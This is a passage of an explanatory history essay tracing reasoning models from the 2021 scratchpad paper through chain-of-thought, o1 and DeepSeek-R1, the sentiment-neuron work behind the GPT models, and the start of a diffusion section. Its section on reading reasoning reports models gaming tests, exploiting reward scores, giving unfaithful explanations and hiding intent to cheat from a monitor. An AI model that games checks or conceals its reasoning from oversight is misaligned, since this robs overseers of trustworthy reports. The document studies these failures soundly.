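A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. Less than three years earlier, Nye, Andreassen and ten colleagues at Google and MIT had trained language models to write out their working for long addition. In *Show Your Work* (2021), they called this written working a scratchpad. The format has changed little since, so its influence is easier to trace than that of the work on altered photographs. But the paper supplied only part of what made reasoning models powerful, and a leading conference rejected it.

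### Why it helps to write the steps down

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single digits. A Transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can't spend longer on a hard token than on an easy one. A model that answers immediately must fit the whole calculation into the few passes that produce the answer.

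The sum of 58,746 and 41,257 is 100,003, but if the first number ended in 2 instead of 6, the sum would be 99,999. The last digit of the first number determines the first digit of the answer here because a carry from the last column runs through all the others. A model that answers directly writes the leftmost digit first, so it must work out the entire chain of carries before writing anything.

With a scratchpad, the model can start on the right, as children do at school:

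| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 6 + 7 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 8 + 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the leading 1 of 100,003. For each line, the model needs only two digits and the carry from the line before, which it can read in its own text. Longer numbers need more lines, but the lines don't get harder.

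Nye and colleagues expected two further benefits. When a model has to write down a definite digit, it discards any slight inaccuracy in its internal numbers that might otherwise grow from step to step. People can also read the steps to find common mistakes and improve the format.

### How much power intermediate text adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, later studied what the extra text makes possible, using an idealised Transformer that writes intermediate text before answering. Without that text, the model can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. If some widely held conjectures are true, it therefore cannot do many tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as working out the order of five cups after a long series of swaps, or decide whether a route connects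 two points in a network of one-way links.

Their main result relates intermediate text to the running time of an ordinary computer:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

CoT(t) is the set of problems the Transformer can solve with about t intermediate tokens, and TIME(t) is the set a simple computer can solve in about t steps. The formula leaves out some small factors. The left half means the Transformer can carry out one step of a computer program for each token it writes. The right half means a computer can imitate the whole process in roughly t² + n² steps, which limits the Transformer's power.

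What the Transformer can do therefore depends heavily on how much text it writes. If the text grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so that 1,000 tokens of input get about ten tokens of working, the Transformer gains little or nothing. If the text grows in proportion to the input, the Transformer can keep track of the cups. If the text may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the Transformer can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, which is computer scientists' usual standard for what is feasible. With no limit, it can do anything a computer can, according to the overview of such results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

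There is also no point at which more steps stop adding power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable number of steps r that is at least as large as the input, and any ε above zero,

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

The symbol means that the second set contains everything in the first, plus more. Some problems, for instance, can be solved in n^1.01 steps but not in a number of steps proportional to n. Combining the earlier results directly would have shown a gap only between t steps and t⁹.

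These theorems describe what a network could compute with perfectly chosen weights, which training may never find. For example, a circuit of fixed depth can work out all the carries in an addition at once, so the theorems don't rule out a Transformer that adds correctly when answering directly. When models fail at addition, it is probably because this shortcut is hard to learn. Readers in 2021 did not have these proofs. Nye and colleagues mentioned a much cruder limit in a footnote and doubted that it mattered in practice.

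### Addition, polynomials and Python

The team started with language models pretrained on web pages and dialogue, with 2 million to 137 billion parameters. For addition, they used models of up to 1 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 100,000 problems with numbers of one to eight digits. They trained some models to give only the answer and others to write out the steps of long addition first.

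Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad learned to add, while those without one failed even at the largest size tested. The researchers then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training. Models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved with size. This was the paper's most promising result because it suggested that the models had learned something like the general procedure for addition. But in 2022 Google researchers trained models with scratchpads on other kinds of problem and found that they did well at the lengths used in training but poorly at longer ones.

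The models with a scratchpad also received more information during training, which might have explained their success. To check this, Nye and colleagues then trained these models to answer directly. The resulting models did no better than ones that had never seen the steps, so the benefit seems to come mainly from writing the steps while answering.

The other tasks were evaluating polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, and predicting what a short Python program outputs. For the programs, the scratchpad listed each line as the computer would execute it, followed by the value of every variable. The table gives the share of test problems the models got right.

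| Task | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, after further training | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple artificial programs, three examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Simple artificial programs, after further training | 20% | 41.5% |
| Human-written problems, small training set | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| The same, with 17,000 added programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |
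| The same, with still more data | not tested | 26.6% |

The 26.5% depends on a lenient scoring rule that accepted a correct final value even under the wrong variable name. The model made this naming mistake so often that it would have got almost nothing right under the original scoring. The human-written test set was also easier than it might have been, because the team kept only the 212 of 500 problems whose steps fitted into 512 tokens.

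The results on human-written problems are the least impressive but the most informative. With few training examples, the scratchpad made the model worse. The team then had the model write thousands of new programs, ran them in Python to get the correct steps, and trained on those. Accuracy with the scratchpad more than tripled, while accuracy without it halved. Written steps let the model benefit from data that a computer could produce and check automatically. Such data later became the basis for training reasoning models. But the model trained on the most data solved 54% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 62% for the original.

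### A split decision at ICLR

The scratchpad paper went first to the main ICLR 2022 conference, which rejected it with scores of 3, 8, 8 and 3, according to *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2022 OpenReview Data* by fedebotu (2021). That list doesn't include the reviews, so it doesn't show whether the two reviewers who gave the paper an 8 expected wide use or simply liked the experiments.

The paper's average score of 5.5 made acceptance uncertain. According to Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, the conference accepted 32% of submissions, with a mean score of 6.60 for accepted papers and 4.68 for rejected ones. Some other papers with an average of 5.5 were accepted. But of the nine submissions on fedebotu's list with exactly two 3s and two 8s, eight were rejected and the ninth has no recorded decision. The outcome may therefore have depended as much on how the conference treated disagreement among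 reviewers as on anything particular to scratchpads.

*Show Your Work* then appeared at an ICLR workshop on deep learning for code, a smaller and more specialised venue. The abstract of the workshop version (2022) ends with the belief that the result is "an early indication of the potential power of intermediate computation within language models". The prediction was correct but fairly general, and the sentence isn't in the abstract released in November 2021. The team may have added it in early 2022, after other Google researchers had shown that written steps help with ordinary word problems, so it is weaker evidence of foresight than it first appears.

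### Written steps before the scratchpad

Zaremba and Sutskever's *Learning to Execute* (2014) trained a recurrent network with only about 2.5 million weights to predict the output of short Python programs. The network read each program one character at a time and gave its answer without writing any steps. The two researchers, who had also co-written the 2013 paper on altered images, knew that the network could do only a limited amount of computation, so they chose programs that a computer could evaluate in a single pass with a fixed amount of memory.

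Zaremba and Sutskever's network reached 99% accuracy at adding nine-digit numbers, but they gave it the correct earlier digits of the answer as it predicted each new one. They wrote that it would almost surely do worse on its own, so the result doesn't show that a scratchpad is unnecessary. In a separate memory test, showing the network the same input twice improved its accuracy. They suggested that the repetition gave the network a chance to correct mistakes before answering. They had therefore noticed that extra processing could help, but they did not go on to let the network produce that processing itself.

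Written explanations came next, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017). Ling, Yogatama and colleagues collected 100,000 algebra questions with answers and rationales, which are solutions in words and formulas. They trained a model to produce the rationale before the answer, and described the intermediate steps as scaffolding for a calculation too complicated to learn directly. This was most of the idea behind the scratchpad, in ordinary language and four years earlier, but without a large pre-trained model to build on.

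In October 2021, a month before the scratchpad paper, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems with written solutions. A model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a solution and 5.2% when it had to give the answer immediately. The team also trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. They had the first model write 100 solutions to each problem and chose the one the verifier rated highest. With the verifier's help, the small model slightly outperformed one about thirty times its size. Anyone who compared the two papers in December 2021 would have found much the same benefit from written steps in both, though the steps in the OpenAI paper were closer to ordinary language.

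Hobbyists had found the effect even earlier. According to Gwern, users of GPT-3 and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on it, noticed in July 2020 that the model got most arithmetic problems wrong but could often solve them when prompted to write a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the steps. This required no further training, which was evidence that a large model already had the ability. But the evidence consisted of scattered examples, with no measurement of how often the trick failed.

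At the end of November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, announced the Visible Thoughts Project. It offered $200,000 for the first text-adventure stories annotated with the thoughts behind each passage, and another $1 million for a larger collection. The institute wanted to know whether training on such thoughts would make models easier to understand, and mentioned better performance only as a possible side effect. Within about two years, at least four groups with different aims had begun getting language models to write out their thinking.

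### From worked examples to one sentence

In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed how to get a language model to write out intermediate steps, which they called a chain of thought, without further training. They put a few problems with worked solutions in the prompt, usually eight, followed by the problem to be solved, and the model imitated the worked solutions. Google's PaLM model, which had 540 billion weights, solved 18% of the problems in GSM8K when the examples gave only the answers and 57% when they included the steps. The previous best result, from a specially trained GPT-3 with a verifier, was slightly lower than 57%.

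Two control experiments helped explain the gain. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, it did no better than when it answered directly, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Explaining the answer afterwards did not help either, so the steps had to come first. Models with fewer than about 10 billion weights wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse with them than without.

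One of Wei's co-authors, Maarten Bosma, had also worked on the scratchpad paper. The methods differ mostly in who designs the steps. Nye and colleagues had written a strict format for each task, and called having to do so a drawback. A chain of thought is ordinary prose, so the same approach works for arithmetic, common sense and puzzles.

In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues removed the examples as well. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, then used a second prompt to ask for the final answer. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Impact of "Let's think step by step is all you need"*, a reader inferred that models benefit from using their text as a "cognitive workspace", and asked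 how much progress a more natural workspace would bring. So far, developers have mostly let models write more text instead.

### Learning from attempts that reach the right answer

Prompting can only bring out reasoning a model is already capable of. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, a method for improving that reasoning through training. The model writes solutions to many problems with known answers, then trains on the solutions that reach the correct answer. When it gets a problem wrong, it sees the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The cycle then repeats with the improved model.

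On a test of common-sense questions, a model with 6 billion weights got 60.0% right after training on answers alone and 72.5% after STaR. GPT-3, about thirty times larger and trained on answers alone, got 73.0%. On GSM8K the small model improved only from 5.8% to 10.7%. The team also used the scratchpad paper's addition task, which links the two papers directly. They noted that keeping only successful attempts is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

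A model can earn this reward by reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. In May 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this problem by having people label about 800,000 individual steps in solutions to competition problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers only, then had each pick the best of 1,860 solutions to every test problem. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The labels were expensive, and the experiment did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions.

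### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74%, and it solved 83% when its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem was used. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. OpenAI described the method only in outline and showed users a summary instead of the full reasoning.

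The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more in January 2025. It started with a large language model that had so far learned only to predict text, and skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked examples. Instead, it asked the model to write its thinking between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A program rewarded correct answers and the proper format. For each question the model made several attempts, and the training algorithm compared their rewards:

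Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. Suppose one of four attempts is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Over many questions, the steps that tend to lead to right answers become more common, so nobody has to mark individual steps.

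The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same exam, and its reasoning grew longer during training, though no one had asked for longer reasoning. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek began training its final model, R1, with several thousand readable examples. R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek had also tried scoring individual reasoning steps but stopped, partly because the model learned to exploit the scores.

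The formula also shows why this method needs a model that is already capable. If every attempt is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of getting at least one of sixteen attempts right, compared with 97% for a model that succeeds 20% of the time. The models of 2021 would have produced few successes to learn from except on easy problems.

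Written reasoning is still standard. Le and colleagues, writing in November 2026, describe intermediate steps as a feature of modern AI systems.

### What came from the scratchpad paper

The scratchpad paper supplied the format that DeepSeek's models use, in which the model writes its working between two markers and then gives the answer. The paper also gave good evidence that the steps help because the model writes them before answering, and its explanation, based on computation per token, still holds.

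Nye and colleagues did not supply the training method for reasoning models, but they came close to describing it. They called learning to use the scratchpad without worked examples "a clear next step", and suggested using reinforcement learning to reward models for right answers. They hoped that a model that had learned to use the scratchpad for addition could then use it for polynomials. This was a specific and well-reasoned forecast, published almost three years before o1. It was wrong in one detail, because they wanted the reward to shrink as the scratchpad grew longer, whereas the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 improved largely by writing more.

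The paper also worked at a much smaller scale than later reasoning models. Its scratchpads had to fit into 512 tokens, and it noted that many problems would need far more. Reasoning models may write tens of thousands. They also start from language models that are much stronger, for reasons that have little to do with scratchpads.

OpenAI has published too little about o1 to show how much the scratchpad paper influenced the company, which had its own line of work, from grade-school math problems to scoring individual steps. Given the work of Cobbe's group and the hobbyists' discovery, reasoning models would very likely have appeared without the paper, perhaps at about the same time.

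### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers trained models to write out their reasoning because it improved the answers, but it also gave people something to inspect. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. Its reasoning often included an explicit plan to cheat. A second model, used as a monitor, caught 95% of the cheating when it had access to the reasoning and 60% when it had access only to the actions.

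This was largely unplanned. Nye and colleagues had found it useful to read scratchpads, but they did so to correct the format, not to catch a model misbehaving. The Visible Thoughts Project had come closer, since its purpose was to make a model's thinking readable. But it expected to pay people to write out the thoughts, whereas reasoning models developed much of their style by being rewarded for right answers.

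A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" on new questions and gave plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where a reasoning model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

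These findings can largely be reconciled. The theoretical results suggest that a Transformer has to write out intermediate results on a sufficiently long calculation, because it can't do all the work internally. Picking "(A)" takes no such calculation, so the text around it may play no part in the choice. Monitoring should therefore work best for complicated plans and worst for simple biases. Even for complicated plans, its success depends on how developers train the model. When Baker's group penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating.

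### The view from December 2021

A careful reader of the scratchpad paper in December 2021 could have been confident that the problem mattered. GPT-3 had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits, and models could write programs whose output they could not predict. The reader would also have had good reasons to favour this method. Rival proposals, some of which the paper cites, required new kinds of network that could adjust how long they computed. The scratchpad worked with existing language models and helped more as those models grew, and its success was consistent with what OpenAI's researchers and GPT-3's users had found independently.

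Doubts about the work were also reasonable. A computer can add numbers and run Python perfectly with very little computation, so it wasn't obvious why anyone would want a model with 137 billion weights to do so with 26.6% accuracy. The steps came from procedures that people already knew how to program, and when there was little data, the steps made the results worse. The two reviewers who gave the paper a 3 may have had such objections.

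The reader could still have predicted that models would soon write out their steps on many kinds of problem, and that somebody would try rewarding them for right answers. Both forecasts required only reading the scratchpad paper and the paper on grade-school maths, and following what hobbyists were doing. Predicting o1 would also have required guessing how strong language models would be by 2024, because rewarding right answers works only once a model already gets some right. And it would have been hard to justify choosing the scratchpad paper over the one on grade-school maths, which had a comparable result and a more practical subject, and came from the company that later built o1.

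## Text prediction on product reviews and the GPT models

Reasoning models build on abilities that language models acquire mostly by predicting text. In early 2017 it wasn't clear that such training could teach a network anything so useful. That April, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described a network that had learned to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones, although it was trained only to predict the next character. The paper was mainly a study of what one model had learned from one narrow kind of text, and it introduced no new kind of network or training goal. Fourteen months later, Radford and Sutskever helped produce GPT, the first in the series of models that led to ChatGPT.

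### Pretraining before 2017

To train a classifier that sorts reviews by sentiment, people normally have to label thousands of examples. Unlabelled text is plentiful, and pretraining uses it to prepare a network before it sees any labels. *A History of Large Language Models* mentions two early attempts. In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston reused a neural language model for several other language tasks, and in 2010 Joseph Turian and colleagues improved existing software by adding learned word vectors to its inputs.

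In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) pretrained a whole recurrent network at Google. They compared training it to predict the next word with training it to autoencode, which meant compressing an entire text into one vector and then reproducing the text from it. They then used the resulting weights as the starting point for a classifier, which they trained on labelled examples. The table gives the percentage of test items each version got wrong when trained without outside data or other adjustments to the training.

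| Test | No pretraining | Predicting what comes next | Autoencoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 13.5 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 20.3 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| Newsgroup emails | 18.0 | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 13.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Small photographs, row by row | 26.0 | 18.0 | 25.1 |

Prediction did better than autoencoding on three of the five tests. Dai and Le still concentrated on the autoencoder. It did better on IMDB, their first test, and gave the best result on the encyclopedia entries after some changes to the training. They suggested that prediction was a short-term goal, so the network might learn only enough to guess the next few words. It is uncertain how much worse prediction did on IMDB, because their text gives its error rate as 8.98% and their table gives 7.64%.

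In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, one reviewer correctly believed the paper was "destined to have impact", and expected other researchers to adopt the method because it was simple and gave consistent results. But the forecast was partly about the wrong method, because this reviewer summarised the paper as being about autoencoding. Another reviewer praised the autoencoder as extremely elegant, and only one of the four treated text prediction as an equal alternative. A further reviewer asked what would happen if the network first trained on Wikipedia, as a successful method did in 2018.

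Other researchers soon chose text prediction. Takeru Miyato, Dai and Ian Goodfellow used it in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) and found it very effective on every dataset they tried. Their best system classified 94.1% of the IMDB reviews correctly, a higher accuracy than the OpenAI network reached a year later. By 2017, specialists already knew that training a network to predict text helped it classify text.

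### Finding the sentiment unit

Radford and colleagues suspected that earlier general-purpose networks had done poorly on reviews because they were too small and had been trained on novels. They therefore trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion characters. The network had a single layer of 4,096 units and roughly 80 million weights. They trained it for one pass through the reviews, which took about a month on four GPUs.

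They measured its predictions in bits per character:

bits per character = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N) / N

Here pₜ is the probability the network gave to the character that actually came next. The final score was 1.12 bits, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.46. A network that guessed evenly among the 256 possible values would score 8 bits. (Strictly, the network predicted bytes, and a few characters take more than one.)

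Tracking a reviewer's mood can improve this score. Suppose the next word is "terrible", and a network that uses the earlier complaints gives it a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1. That saves about 2.3 bits on one word, and the same information will help again later in the review. Radford and colleagues thought this was a likely reason for the network to represent sentiment, but they called the precise form of that representation an open question.

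To find out what the network had learned, they stopped training it, had it read labelled reviews, and recorded the values of its units at the end of each. They then trained a simple classifier on those values:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b)))

where h₁ to h₄₀₉₆ are the units' values, and w₁ to w₄₀₉₆ and b are the numbers the classifier learns. During this training they added a penalty proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|, which drives a weight to zero unless its unit helps enough to justify the cost. The classifier ended up using surprisingly few units. When the team looked more closely, they found that one unit took clearly different values for positive and negative reviews.

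Applying a single cut-off value to this unit classified the IMDB reviews with 92.30% accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy to 92.88%, or 145 more correct reviews out of 25,000. A strong older method based on counting short runs of words had reached 91.87%.

### Few labels, a manual setting and a ceiling

The network's main advantage was that it needed very few labels. It set a record of 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The previous best, 90.2%, came from a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the network needed 11 labelled sentences to match an established neural network trained on all 6,920, and 232 to match the 30 models.

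Radford and colleagues also had the network generate reviews with the sentiment unit fixed at a chosen value. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever! Stays in place and holds it's shape." At −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of these negative reviews still contained praise, perhaps because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training text. But the experiment showed that the unit influenced what the network generated, which a correlation with the labels could not have shown.

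The results were much weaker on other material. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier that counted words and phrases. The team called this a capacity ceiling and suggested several explanations: Amazon reviews seldom discuss hospitality or atmosphere, the network seemed to retain mostly the last few sentences of a long review, and a simple classifier on top of a fixed network can learn only so much from additional labels. The network also did poorly at judging how closely two image captions were related in meaning.

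### How special was the unit?

In the 2018 revision of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, submitted to ICLR, the team reported training a second, nearly identical network. Its best single unit reached 92.42% on IMDB, so the first unit was not a fluke of one training run. But both networks used the same design and the same reviews, so this result is weak evidence about other models.

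In an independent study, *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that removing the unit barely reduced a classifier's accuracy and sometimes improved it. They also found that a classifier using 100 random units could do better than one using the sentiment unit alone. These findings are compatible with the original scores, because one unit can summarise information that many others also carry, but they undermine the idea that the network stored nearly all its information about sentiment in that unit. Sutskever and his co-authors had argued in the 2013 paper on altered images that units carry meaning together rather than individually.

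Later work on controlling models has mostly followed the 2013 view. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly offered a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers had produced this behaviour by amplifying a pattern spread over many units, much as the OpenAI team had fixed the value of a single unit. For the GPT models, the number of units that carried the sentiment mattered little, as long as predicting text had taught the network to recognise it.

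### Reactions in 2017

OpenAI's researchers wrote in the announcement that they were very surprised. They believed the effect was "a general property of certain large neural networks" trained to predict the next part of their input, and thought that training such networks on a lot of data might be a good way to produce reusable knowledge. For further work, they suggested a larger network and a broader collection of text, both of which became part of the GPT series. They also suggested predicting video frames and using models that work on several timescales at once, which the GPT models did not need. Their forecast was cautious, and they had an interest in their own result, but they identified the method and gave a reason for pursuing it.

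Jack Clark, who is listed among the announcement's authors, mentioned it only briefly near the end of his weekly newsletter, after items on StarCraft, industrial robots and crop-spraying drones. He called it "a surprising, mysterious result" (Clark, 2017, *Import AI Newsletter 37*). The public was more interested than that placement suggests. According to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, the announcement received 603 points on the technology forum Hacker News, second among OpenAI's posts that year to one about letting AI agents play Grand Theft Auto V. Futurism's *The Sentiment Neuron* largely repeated the company's account, so it is evidence of attention rather than of independent judgment.

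More useful opinions appear in *Transfer Learning with OpenAI's Unsupervised Sentiment Neuron*, a discussion on the forum of fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning. Someone who didn't have the resources for a month of training asked whether the published weights might help with other text. One person replied that the model looked "pretty cool" but would probably fail outside reviews, and cited the paper's warning. Others suggested adding the model's values to existing systems or fine-tuning the whole network for a new task. The sceptic was right about that network, but the other suggestions resembled methods that worked well the following year.

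Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview* lists 337 acceptances among 1,013 submissions, and the revised sentiment paper is not among the 337 papers in ML Anthology's *ICLR 2018*. The conference may have rejected it or the team may have withdrawn it, so its absence isn't good evidence that reviewers underestimated it.

### ULMFiT, ELMo and the first GPT

Two other groups made pretrained language models widely useful in early 2018. In January Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, and Sebastian Ruder released ULMFiT. They trained a recurrent language model on Wikipedia, continued its training on text from the target task, and then fine-tuned it as a classifier. It got 4.6% of the IMDB reviews wrong, compared with 7.1% for OpenAI's network. On one test, with 100 labelled examples, it matched the accuracy of a network without pretraining that had about a hundred times as many. In February Matthew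 Peters and colleagues, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, released ELMo. They fed the internal values of a language model into existing systems and set records on six tasks, including answering questions and finding names.

OpenAI released GPT in June 2018, in the paper *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. It replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer and predicted pieces of words instead of characters. It also trained on about 7,000 unpublished books. In 2017 Radford and colleagues had called it unrealistic to expect a network trained on books, largely romance and fantasy, to capture the exact sentiment of a review. The GPT team used that same collection, but they fine-tuned all the weights for each task, so the network could adapt to reviews afterwards. During fine-tuning they combined two objectives:

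total error = error on the task + 0.5 × error in predicting the text

GPT set records on 9 of 12 tasks, including answering exam questions about a passage and choosing the sensible ending to a story. But it scored 91.3% at classifying the sentiment of the Stanford sentences, slightly below the 2017 network's 91.8%, so anyone following only that benchmark would have seen no progress.

One experiment measured the effects of pretraining and the Transformer separately. GPT's average score across the tasks was 74.7. Without pretraining it fell to 59.9, and with a recurrent network in place of the Transformer it fell to 69.1. Pretraining therefore contributed more than the change of network, although a better recurrent network might have come closer to the Transformer's score. GPT had 117 million weights and the 2017 network trained on reviews had roughly 82 million, so size explains little of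 the improvement.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on about 8 million web pages. The researchers tested it without fine-tuning. They had tried to remove non-English pages from the training data, and only about 10 megabytes of the remaining 40 gigabytes of text were in French. GPT-2 could still translate French into English after seeing a few example pairs in its prompt. It scored 11.5 BLEU, which was too low to be useful as a translator and far below the 33.5 of the best system that had learned without paired translations. But the researchers had not trained it to translate, and they had not expected it to do so well.

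GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion weights. On SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tests, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples of each task in its prompt and no change to its weights. BERT, a pretrained Transformer that Google had released in October 2018, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on the full training data, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3's results varied by task, and it did no better than chance at identifying whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

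In 2017 OpenAI's researchers needed 11 labelled sentences and a separate classifier to use what their network had learned. By 2020 a user could describe a task in the prompt, and the same model could attempt many different tasks. This made a general assistant practical, and OpenAI later trained such models on human comparisons to produce InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

### Would GPT have appeared without the reviews?

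In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, Sutskever called the sentiment result the precursor to GPT-1 and said it had influenced OpenAI's thinking a lot. He recalled that the hard part had been realising that predicting the next token was a worthwhile goal. He said the team immediately saw the Transformer's value when it appeared, and trained GPT-1.

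This recollection dates from the day after GPT-4's release, when people had every reason to see the early work as a step towards it. But OpenAI had already supported the main point in its June 2018 announcement of GPT, where it said it had developed the approach following its sentiment work. GPT was not yet famous, so its researchers had less reason to construct a flattering history.

In 2015, Dai and Le published a method that let a network learn usefully from unlabelled text, and they thanked Sutskever by name for his help. The 2017 paper also describes their results. This makes it harder to accept Sutskever's statement that in 2016 nobody had any idea how to make a network learn usefully from unlabelled data. He may have meant a fully general solution, which nobody had, but text prediction had received more attention than he remembered.

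The opposing view is that the sentiment unit was a curiosity, and that larger computers and the Transformer would have led to GPT anyway. Radford gave this view some support when he told Wired in 2023 that he had made more progress in two weeks with the Transformer than in the previous two years. The publication record supports it more strongly. At the end of April 2017, weeks after the sentiment paper, Peters and colleagues posted a forerunner of ELMo that used a pretrained language model to find names in text. By early 2018, *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, by Google researchers, had described a Transformer that worked purely by predicting the next token, and GPT borrowed its design. ULMFiT had meanwhile demonstrated pretraining on general text followed by fine-tuning. Somebody would almost certainly have combined these ideas within a year or two, and Google's work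 on BERT suggests it would have happened sooner.

It's less certain that somebody else would have built GPT-2 and GPT-3 as quickly. BERT, which learned by filling in missing words and needed fine-tuning for each task, did better than GPT on the usual benchmarks, and many researchers adopted its approach. OpenAI instead kept predicting the next token, made the models much larger and stopped fine-tuning them for each test. The GPT-2 paper cited the sentiment result as evidence that a language model can perform a specific task, so the result was still part of the company's reasoning in 2019. Yet Sutskever also told Huang that he had believed from early on that good prediction would produce useful knowledge and that bigger networks would be better. If he remembers correctly, the sentiment result strengthened a belief he already held. It may have helped OpenAI persist, but no document shows that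 the company would have given up without it.

By April 2017, the 2016 paper by Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had reported better classification scores than the sentiment work, and Dai and Le had published a more adaptable method. The sentiment work stood out because its researchers said they expected the effect to extend to other large networks, and their employer, OpenAI, could afford to test this. That gave readers good reason to watch what OpenAI did next, but little reason to expect a general assistant, since the network couldn't yet outperform word counts on Yelp reviews.

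## The 2015 diffusion paper and image generators

Diffusion, the method behind many of today's image generators, took about seven years to get from its first paper to a popular product, whereas OpenAI went from a network trained on product reviews to the first GPT in fourteen months. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues introduced diffusion in March 2015 in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. Other researchers didn't get excellent images out of it until 2020, and most people first saw the results in 2022, through DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Researchers who study citations call this pattern delayed recognition, and they have measured how common it is.

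### From image to noise and back

A drop of ink in water starts as a dark, complicated shape and spreads until the water is evenly pale. Physicists can describe each small step of this process and, if the steps are small enough, its reverse. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford interested in this branch of physics, applied the idea to images with three colleagues. They repeatedly added a little random noise to every pixel until nothing of the image was left, then trained a neural network to undo each step.

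A single step changes a pixel's value x as follows:

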